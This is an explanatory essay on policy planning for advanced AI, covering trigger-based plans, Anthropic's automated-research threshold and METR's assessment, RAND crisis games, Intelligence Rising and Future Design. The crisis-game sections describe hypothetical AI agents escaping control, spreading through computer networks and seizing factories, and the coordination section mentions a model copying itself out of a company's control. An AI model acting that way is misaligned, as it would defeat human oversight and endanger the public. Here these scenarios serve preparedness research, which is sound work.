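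Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models that rest on different assumptions. This helps if the differences between their results are informative. For example, if a strategy fails only in models where AI research speeds itself up, officials know which assumption to investigate. But several models can all omit the same important factor, and running a poor model a thousand times adds no evidence beyond its assumptions. Precise-looking charts could make a policy seem better tested than it is.

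RAND's own researchers have turned to games to study AGI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that games can help when people don't yet know which factors matter or how they are related. A simulation requires somebody to write those relationships down first.

They can for narrower questions. Suppose a government agency must test every powerful new AI system before release. It can test 30 systems in its first year and plans to hire enough people to test ten more each year. Developers submit 20 systems in the first year, and nobody knows how fast that number will grow. By the fifth year the agency can test 70 systems, so it can keep up if submissions grow by less than about 37% a year. If it hires only half as many people as planned, the limit falls to about 26%.

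Officials can see that this plan is fragile without agreeing on a forecast. They could charge developers a fee for each submission and use the money to hire testers, so that capacity grows with demand. The agency would then cope with much faster growth unless there were too few qualified testers to hire, so the next set of runs should vary the supply of qualified testers.

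## Plans with triggers: from flood defence to AI safety policies

A strategy that holds up in many futures can be carried out in stages. In adaptive planning, people take the steps that make sense now, prepare later ones, and decide in advance what would make them begin the next. They watch indicators, called signposts, and start a prepared action or review when an indicator reaches a set value, called a trigger. Flood planners have worked this way for more than a decade, and AI companies do something similar in their safety policies.

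### London's plan for a rising sea

In 1953, a North Sea storm surge killed more than 300 people in eastern England. The government built the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that close across the river during dangerous tides, but it didn't come into operation until 1982. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, wanted to start earlier next time. Its Thames Estuary 2100 Plan (2012) set out how London could cope with anything from a modest rise in sea level to an extreme 2.7 metres by the end of the century.

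The planners first listed their options. They could raise the river walls and improve the existing barrier, let some low-lying land flood to relieve the city, build a new barrier further downstream, or close off the estuary with a permanent barrage and locks. They then estimated how far the sea could rise before each option stopped working.

This makes the argument about dates less important. Scientists who disagree about how high the sea will be in 2080 can still agree on the water level at which a wall becomes too low. The planners could also see which early steps kept later options open. For example, leaving land free for a future barrier costs fairly little, while allowing houses there could rule the barrier out.

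The agency then chose ten signposts, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. Engineers think the barrier would become unreliable if it regularly closed more than about 50 times a year, because they need time to maintain it. It usually closes a handful of times a year, but in the winter of 2013–14 it closed 50 times, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. An automatic rule might have committed the country to a new barrier because of one wet winter. The planners look for a trend instead, so somebody has to judge whether a bad year is part of one.

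They also review the whole plan about every ten years. After the first full review, in 2023, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It now wants to choose the barrier's long-term replacement or upgrade by 2040 and have it ready by 2070. The review changed the plan even though nobody will know for decades whether these dates are right.

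### How early a trigger has to fire

If a measure takes ten years to build, its trigger must fire ten years before anyone needs it. Planners can turn this into a water level:

trigger level = limit − (yearly rise × lead time).

Suppose that London's defences can cope with another 90 cm of sea-level rise, and that the sea rises 8 mm a year. A measure that takes ten years to complete needs to start by the time the sea has risen 82 cm. One that takes 30 years, such as replacing the barrier, needs a trigger at 66 cm, or at 54 cm if the sea rises 12 mm a year. These lead times have to include noticing the problem, arguing about it and finding the money, as well as construction.

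The arithmetic is much harsher for something that keeps doubling. On the METR figures that GO-Science cited, the length of software task AI could complete about half the time doubled roughly every three months, reaching 12 hours in February 2026. For a doubling time d and a lead time L, the formula becomes

trigger level = limit ÷ 2^(L/d).

Say a government wants a safeguard in place before AI can do two-week projects (80 hours of work). If the safeguard takes a year to prepare, the length of the tasks AI can do will double four times in the meantime, so the trigger has to be 80 ÷ 16 = 5 hours. If it takes two years, the trigger has to be about 19 minutes. Few ministers would spend much money just because AI could do a 19-minute task. But if they wait until AI can do 80-hour projects and then take a year to prepare, it will be doing eight-month projects by the time the safeguard is ready.

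If the trend slows down, the early trigger will have wasted money. Governments can reduce that cost by shortening the lead time, as flood planners do when they keep land free for a barrier. If officials have already drafted the law and hired the testers, and need only three more months, they can set the trigger later, at 40 hours.

### RAND's advice on using AGI forecasts

In April 2026, RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study of what governments should do with unreliable forecasts of AGI. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The researchers don't endorse any date for AGI. They recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They say officials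 should pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with, including some in which AGI comes soon.

Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing power and investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, as fairly robust signals. But they have little confidence in forecasts of particular years or of economic effects. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a predicted date would change under a different investment policy.

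They then sort policies by how much each depends on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it being further off. Officials should state these assumptions openly and plan to revisit them. Some other policies are useful on any timeline, and others should depend on particular kinds of evidence.

| Policy | When to act | Examples |
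|---|---|---|
| General capacity | Now, whatever the timeline | Technical expertise, ways to test AI, international forums |
| Security and safety | When AI shows a dangerous ability, even before release | Measures against AI that helps design pathogens |
| Research and innovation | Continuously | Training researchers, building computing infrastructure |
| Economic adjustment | When effects on jobs or wages appear | Retraining, unemployment insurance |

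Economic adjustment also has a long lead time, although it seems the easiest to leave until later. A government may need years to pass laws, set aside money and build up retraining programmes. Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare the system in advance and use economic evidence to decide when to expand it. They add that if AI quickly replaced many kinds of mental work, retraining might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

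A common argument for preparing early is that being caught unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues accept this for measures like testing capacity, which would be useful anyway. But they warn that the argument can justify almost any precaution. Hasty rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the innovations they prevent.

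They give two examples of concrete triggers: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Either should make officials revise plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

But Sarma and colleagues advise against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, and no single one of these results led governments to change policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute what they mean once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Sarma and colleagues want indicators to prompt a reassessment and give people a shared vocabulary for it.

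This is sensible for expensive actions, since a false alarm then leads to a few meetings instead of an unnecessary shutdown. But reassessment adds to the lead time, and officials who dislike the likely conclusion can keep reassessing. A government could guard against this delay by letting a prepared action go ahead unless a named official publicly explains why it shouldn't. The trigger about software projects also comes too late for anyone who needs a year to prepare. On the trend above, they would have had to start when AI passed the five-hour mark in late 2025, some months before the study came out.

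### Gauges that wear out

A tide gauge measures the same thing after fifty years, but most AI tests stop being useful much sooner. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects. The best model scored about 43% when researchers introduced the test in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguishes between them. Companies may also train models on a test's questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises the score without making the model more capable.

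In April, their list of indicators included FrontierMath as a test on which AI was still well below experts, but by September AI could solve nearly all of it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Sarma and colleagues propose tests with fresh questions every month, secret questions that developers can't train on, and several imperfect indicators instead of a single decisive one. They also think annual assessments would be too slow if AGI is near, and suggest following many signals in real time, as financial traders do.

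Using several indicators makes the result harder to game, but they rarely all support the same conclusion. Somebody then has to weigh them against each other, which makes triggers depend more on judgement.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

AI companies use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they plan stronger safeguards. As with the limits of a flood wall, a company can prepare for a dangerous ability without predicting when it will arrive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has thresholds for AI that could sabotage important institutions, automate research, or help people make chemical or biological weapons.

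The research threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI itself contributed much, and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research.

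Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together had been multiplying effective training resources by 9 each year, the doubled rate would multiply them by about 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 because some readers of an earlier version thought it might mean doubling researchers' productivity rather than the overall rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that these are very different thresholds. Computing power also contributes to progress, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times faster to double the overall rate. Improving them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also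 get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. AI would therefore cross a threshold based on productivity well before progress itself doubled.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all important AI development, and test its models more systematically for bad behaviour. It recommends that the whole industry go further and provide strong evidence that even the most capable states could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. But it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

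The security projects also take a less predictable amount of time than flood defence. Engineers know roughly how long it takes to build a barrier, but nobody knows how long it will take to invent protection that doesn't yet exist, so nobody can calculate how early the trigger should be.

### November 2026

METR had been questioning Anthropic's judgement on this subject for months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse questions. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

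In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator.

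METR then spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. On 5 November, it published its estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. The AI Futures Project used this estimate for its revised forecasts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. It is also unclear how far the result applies to messier work without clear answers.

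Outsiders could not have done this study. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. The unreleased models made that explanation untenable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of data they can't see, and METR acknowledges that much of that data has several plausible interpretations.

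Anthropic changed its position within days. Early in November, it told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, it told investors that it had now met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the last two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

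### Triggers that depend on judgement

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with a range of 1.1 to 2.9. An honest analyst could have described the August evidence as "not yet double" or as "about double", which are almost the same estimate but fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Writing the number down precisely did little to settle whether the threshold had been reached, because the measurement was so imprecise.

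Including expectations in the threshold was still a good idea, because a company that began its security research only after progress had doubled would be far too late, like a flood planner who waited until water came over the wall. But outsiders can check an expectation only afterwards. If the people judging tend to expect too little, as most AI forecasters have, the trigger will fire late. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

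This trigger may have fired late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, nearly four months before the company said so. At twice the old pace, almost eight months' worth of progress would fit into that gap. The delay probably did little harm, since METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. A similar delay could matter much more with stronger models.

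The company making the judgement also bears the burden of acting on it, which gives it a reason to conclude that the threshold hasn't been reached. METR's involvement reduces this problem. Anthropic's declaration came five days after METR published, but the timing doesn't prove that METR's work caused it, especially as the company had already told investors that the threshold was close.

One improvement would be for a company to act once it can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has done this before. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every leading model clearly more capable than Opus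 4.5. Under such a rule, poor measurement leads to more caution. The rule will also cause more false alarms, so it works best for fairly cheap safeguards.

### When the company can rewrite the plan

Anthropic had loosened its commitments before the threshold was met. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model that had passed a relevant threshold only with the required safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had also pledged to stop training past a certain point unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, less than nine months before it declared the research threshold met. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

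There is a reasonable case for flexibility. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that a company that binds itself too tightly may later have to do things that don't improve safety. AI changes quickly, so a company following a rule written in 2023 may work on the wrong danger. The Environment Agency also rewrote its plan, and keeping the 2065 deadline just for consistency would make little sense.

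But the agency used its review to bring work forward, while Anthropic removed a restriction that might soon have become burdensome. The new policy did add regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review of them. In it, Anthropic also promises to delay development if it is about to build a model that crosses the research threshold, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. In a close race, no company would have such evidence, so the promise would not apply when the pressure to compromise on safety was greatest.

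Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, and the company publishes them. This lets outsiders see when a commitment has been weakened but doesn't prevent the company from weakening it. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Companies could set a waiting period for changes that weaken a safeguard and let changes that strengthen one apply immediately. A law would be harder to rewrite, though legislators might take longer to correct a bad threshold.

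### Many companies and no shared response

The Environment Agency plans for one estuary and can coordinate most of the work there, but no one has a comparable role for AI. Mengesha (2026) observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have clear triggers for their own safeguards, but that these are internal and deal with each danger separately. For example, the policies have no explicit response to a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, or to a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. The companies, cloud providers and governments involved might not discuss what to do until the crisis has begun.

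Uncertainty about thresholds makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which people can pay into a common fund to avoid a climate disaster. When they don't know how much money is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who would prefer to cooperate. Each player doubts that the others will pay, so paying alone seems pointless. AI companies are in a similar position if they can't agree on where the danger begins and don't know what their competitors would do.

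Mengesha proposes a public registry to reduce the second kind of uncertainty. A public authority would publish crisis scenarios, and companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps, such as two organisations each assuming that the other would shut down the rented computers. Organisations might also post a bond that they would lose if their trigger fired and they failed to act.

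Companies have reasons to resist, since vague triggers leave them more room to negotiate with regulators and respond to competitors, and keeping indicators up to date costs money. False alarms would damage trust in the system and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms would let harm build up. A bond could encourage companies to file triggers so high that they would never have to act. The authority would need enough expertise to reject such triggers.

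## Day After AGI and Intelligence Rising: practising decisions in games

A written plan can assign a job to an agency that has no power to do it, and nobody may notice until a crisis comes. Officials can look for such gaps in tabletop exercises, where they role-play deciding how to respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds. RAND runs exercises like this called Day After AGI. Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, covers years of competition to build advanced AI instead of a single emergency.

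### Two hours of robot insurgency

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. Smith and colleagues, who describe the game, ask participants to represent the interests of their assigned office without imitating whoever holds it. Participants don't need to prepare. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, with politics and computer vulnerabilities much as they are now.

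An expert first briefs the committee on a cyberattack that has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The committee must still advise the president, including on whether to prepare a military response and whether to shut down digital systems.

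Participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so participants also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised.

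The second turn is set a week later. The committee learns that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Participants decide again what to recommend, then review their earlier advice. Those who wanted to mobilise against China the week before will now find it harder to win its cooperation.

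Much of the discussion was practical. Participants didn't know which systems the government could switch off without switching everything off, or which infrastructure to unplug first. Many of the robots might be imported, so foreign companies would have to help. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches, since a compromised machine might not obey a remote command, while others worried about security and civil rights.

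Notetakers record each session. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs and list the judgements on which decisions depended, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the plans they wished somebody had already written. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four 2025 runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Such players may still raise good questions, but their behaviour is weak evidence of how a real committee would behave.

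### What players keep asking for

Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Some of the later reports draw on many more games than the Robot Insurgency report does. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which a virus made with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether AI makes an existing danger somewhat worse or changes it completely, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

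RAND ran the largest set, 26 games about economic crisis, business and civil society, between April 2025 and May 2026. In *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) found that players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm the safety net. The report's main conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has. But the scenarios assume that AI causes profound economic disruption, so the games can't show how likely it is. They are more useful for learning how officials would try to respond.

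Across the crises, players repeatedly wanted governments to be able to check technical claims for themselves. In the Two Moonshots scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in the six runs had to judge whether either claim was believable, and disagreed about what to do if the claims were true. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those most worried about safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China.

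European officials played ministers in exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 people in each. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressuring the first developer no longer solved the problem. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report that participants had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Participants also spent time that they could have used to respond debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, so they asked for thresholds agreed in advance.

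Players also repeatedly asked for working relationships with AI companies and response plans to be in place before a crisis. These requests are plausible partly because they recur across different countries and dangers. But the exercises share a method, and some of the same people designed and analysed several of them. The designers also ask participants what capabilities they lacked, so it isn't surprising that participants name some. In Robot Insurgency, the designers withhold the attacker's identity during the first turn, and participants then conclude that identifying attackers is important.

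Other evidence can help show whether a need raised in a game is real or a product of the story. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five tabletop exercises with interviews and published research to identify what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks. Many claims made in games are also easy to check afterwards. If players say the government has no list of vulnerable power stations, someone can ask the department responsible.

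### Intelligence Rising plays out the race

In a Day After game, everyone works for the same government and the designers decide what happens between turns, whereas in Intelligence Rising the players largely create the crisis themselves. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

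Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to divide its research effort among AI technologies. Teams make these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some actions secret. The facilitator then decides what happens based on each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power, often rolling dice as well. New technologies help the teams that develop them but also create problems, such as unemployment.

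The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches it can deploy it, and a dice roll then decides whether it is safe, with odds that depend partly on earlier safety research. If several teams deploy their own systems, each team rolls, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of avoiding that ending is 80% with one system, 64% (0.8²) with two, and about 51% with three. A team can therefore make its own AI fairly safe and still reach a bad ending because of another team's system.

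The games tended to go badly in similar ways. Companies raced each other, governments reacted to the previous turn's problems, and teams stole one another's research. Global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, somebody usually broke the agreement.

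No team ever delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, even though many players already knew about AI risks. In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered the option to delay and someone championed safety. The better endings usually came from cooperation between governments or from a pause well before the most advanced systems existed. By the final turn, it was usually too late to build the trust that a pause required.

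### How much of this did the designers put in?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, decided what players' actions led to, and wrote about the results. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so many of their conclusions rely on memory. They also shared lessons with each other throughout, which means their agreement isn't independent.

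Some of the patterns follow from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so citing the game as proof that companies do this would be circular. Government teams were free to act early but mostly didn't, which is better evidence, at least about how people behave when they have two actions per turn and many things to worry about.

A game also has a last turn, after which nobody can punish a broken promise or a reckless decision. Players may have deployed dangerous AI because the session was ending and they wanted to find out what would happen. A real executive would have to live with the result. But real companies have far more money at stake than players, which could make them less cautious.

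The facilitators observed that players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and usually more predictable. Most players came from Europe or the United States, so this mainly shows how Europeans and Americans imagine the Chinese government. The facilitators also noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

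In 2019 and 2020, the designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to prepare players for that possibility. By 2024, the game's pace had turned out to be more accurate than their own forecasts. Players who took it seriously would have been better prepared than people who trusted the typical forecasts of the time, although one lucky choice doesn't show that game designers can predict technology.

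### Do players learn anything?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* thought players became more willing to believe that AI could transform the world, more aware of how other people's plans could defeat their own, and better able to understand the pressures on governments and companies. They stress that these are impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge centre that helped create the game, describes surveys of players before and after a session, which should provide better evidence.

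But even a clear change in players' answers wouldn't show that their judgement had improved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of 89 people at a Harvard event about AI. Their average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that it should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The event clearly changed people's opinions, but nobody knows whether it made them more accurate. A frightening game could also raise players' estimates of risk, whether or not the higher estimates were more accurate.

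Asking people how much they learned has similar problems. *AgentBnB* (2025) tested a cybersecurity tabletop game assisted by a language model on four volunteers, who played for about an hour and then answered questions about what they had learned. This is a reasonable way to improve a game, but people can enjoy an exercise, feel better prepared and still make the same mistakes in a real emergency.

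To find out whether players make better decisions, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a game or another activity, and later test both groups on the same task. *Phishing Awareness via Game-Based Learning* (2025) describes a small trial of this kind. The researchers split 28 people equally between a game about fraudulent emails and a control group, then gave everyone the same quiz on recognising such emails.

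There appear to be no controlled trials of AI crisis games, but experiments on other games offer some guidance. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested computer games that taught people about their own biases, such as confirmation bias. The games reduced these biases by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. Instructional videos reduced them by at least 19% at both times. Unlike crisis games, these games gave players personal feedback and repeated practice on problems with known right answers. The trial with the Challenger business case, in which trained students made better decisions, used one of these games.

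Traci Sitzmann's 2011 review covered 65 studies of computer simulation games used in workplace training. Trainees who played the games scored 14% higher on practical knowledge than comparison groups, but Sitzmann found strong signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. And when the comparison group did something active instead of listening to a lecture, it learned more than the trainees who played games. So a fair test of an AI game would compare it with two hours of discussion about the same crisis, without assigned roles.

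Role-play can also help predict decisions, whether or not the players learn from it. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2011) gave people descriptions of nine real conflicts, with the identities disguised, and asked what the parties would decide. Students who tried to imagine themselves in each party's position were right 33% of the time, and more experienced people were right 31% of the time. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of students acted out the conflicts with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

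This result supports Intelligence Rising more than the Day After games, because the Intelligence Rising teams can react to each other. In Robot Insurgency, no one plays China, so the American officials have to imagine its response, which is close to what failed in Green and Armstrong's experiment. But the conflicts in that experiment had already happened, and forecasters chose from a short list of possible outcomes, advantages that are missing when forecasting an AI race.

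A proper trial of an AI game would have to be fairly large. With 14 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more. If a game improved judgement by 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the gain among newcomers in the Good Judgment Project's main analysis, researchers would need about 175 people per group to detect it. They would need more if people played together, because players in the same game influence each other. RAND's first 52 games had roughly 700 places, so recruiting enough people isn't impossible. The organisers could have half the volunteers play the game immediately and the other half hold a discussion, then ask everyone to respond to a different crisis three months later. Judges who didn't know who had played could score whether people considered several explanations, noticed what they didn't know and avoided steps they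 couldn't undo.

### Lawson's objection

In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were running internal exercises for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe. The companies thought this would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and they expected it within 6 to 12 months. They were also hurrying to inform members of Congress. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, sees this as a repeat of a failed script from 30 years of cybersecurity debate, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and politicians will act only afterwards unless the scenario scares them into acting sooner.

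RAND first used "day after" exercises to study nuclear proliferation and later to study cyberattacks. The name recalls a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In a RAND exercise published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response.

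Lawson also argues that the news media treat a scenario as evidence of the threat it describes. Readers conclude that a disaster must be likely because serious people have rehearsed for it, and the designers' assumptions can then seem like findings. Smith and colleagues chose to focus on loss of control because people often describe the risk as very large, even though it is unclear what form it would take. That is a good reason to rehearse for it, but the game is not evidence that it will happen.

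AI companies have an interest in how Congress sees the danger, and Lawson compares their exercises to sophisticated marketing. The companies may still be right about the risk. RAND doesn't sell AI models, but its exercises have sometimes had a political aim too. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* says the earlier cyber exercises were meant to help build a national consensus on strategy.

Lawson agrees that contingency plans are important, and notes that political scientists have been trying to make wargames more systematic. Girven similarly argues that RAND's games, which aim at "not prediction but preparedness", let people practise and get feedback before a crisis. Smith and colleagues add that governments will probably develop much of their AI policy in response to crises, because AI's possible effects are too uncertain to legislate for beforehand. If so, a government that has never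 discussed who can order a data centre to disconnect will have to decide that during an emergency.

A game may take only two hours of a few officials' time, and the Iran exercise could have been worthwhile even though the attack it described didn't happen. A game does more harm if its vivid story later leads a government to spend money on the wrong danger or pass a bad law. Organisers can reduce that risk by changing the story between runs. For example, half the groups in Robot Insurgency could learn in the second turn that an ordinary criminal gang was responsible, or that a faulty software update caused much of the damage. Measures that players still wanted in these versions would be safer to recommend than ones they wanted only when the AI had gone rogue.

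The companies' expectation is easier to test than any of the games because it has a deadline. If no such attack has happened by October 2027, people should trust the companies' next warning less, though the rehearsed plans may still be useful.

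## Future Design and backcasting: reasoning from a later standpoint

A government can judge the distant effects of a decision correctly and still ignore them. For example, a town council may know that its water pipes will fail in the 2050s but refuse to raise water bills because most of the people who would benefit can't vote yet. Some researchers have therefore tried to give future people a voice in today's decisions.

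In Future Design, which the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues developed, some participants in a discussion speak for people living decades later. Intergenerational Foundation's *Designing the world with future generations in mind* (2022) traces the idea to a dinner at the University of Massachusetts about ten years earlier. During a conversation about the problem that future generations don't exist yet, Saijo suggested that living people could play them.

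### A game with 900 yen at stake

In a study published in 2017, Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues tested the idea on 180 students at Kochi University of Technology. Groups of three played one after another in chains of five groups, with each group standing for a generation. Each group chose between two sums of money and decided how to split the chosen sum among its members. For the first group, Option A paid 3,600 yen and Option B paid 2,700. Each time a group chose A, both options became 900 yen smaller for every group after it.

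If the first four groups all chose A, they would get 3,600, 2,700, 1,800 and 900 yen, or 9,000 in total. If they all chose B, they would get 2,700 each, or 10,800 in total. But no group could gain by choosing B, because later groups could not repay it.

In seven of the 12 chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. This representative was paid out of the current group's money like everyone else, so the role meant arguing against their own interest. Groups with a representative chose B 60% of the time (21 of 35), compared with 28% (7 of 25) for groups without one.

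The representatives also seem to have persuaded the other members of their groups. By the end of the discussion, 54% of those members favoured B, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative. The effect came from groups in which at least one member was not "prosocial" (inclined to share fairly with others). When all three members were prosocial, about half the groups chose B with or without a representative.

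The 60 group decisions came from only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier ones had chosen, so the evidence is weaker than the number of decisions might suggest. Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that Japanese students may have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want. The students could also see the next players in the waiting room, which makes it easier to care about them than about strangers in 2060.

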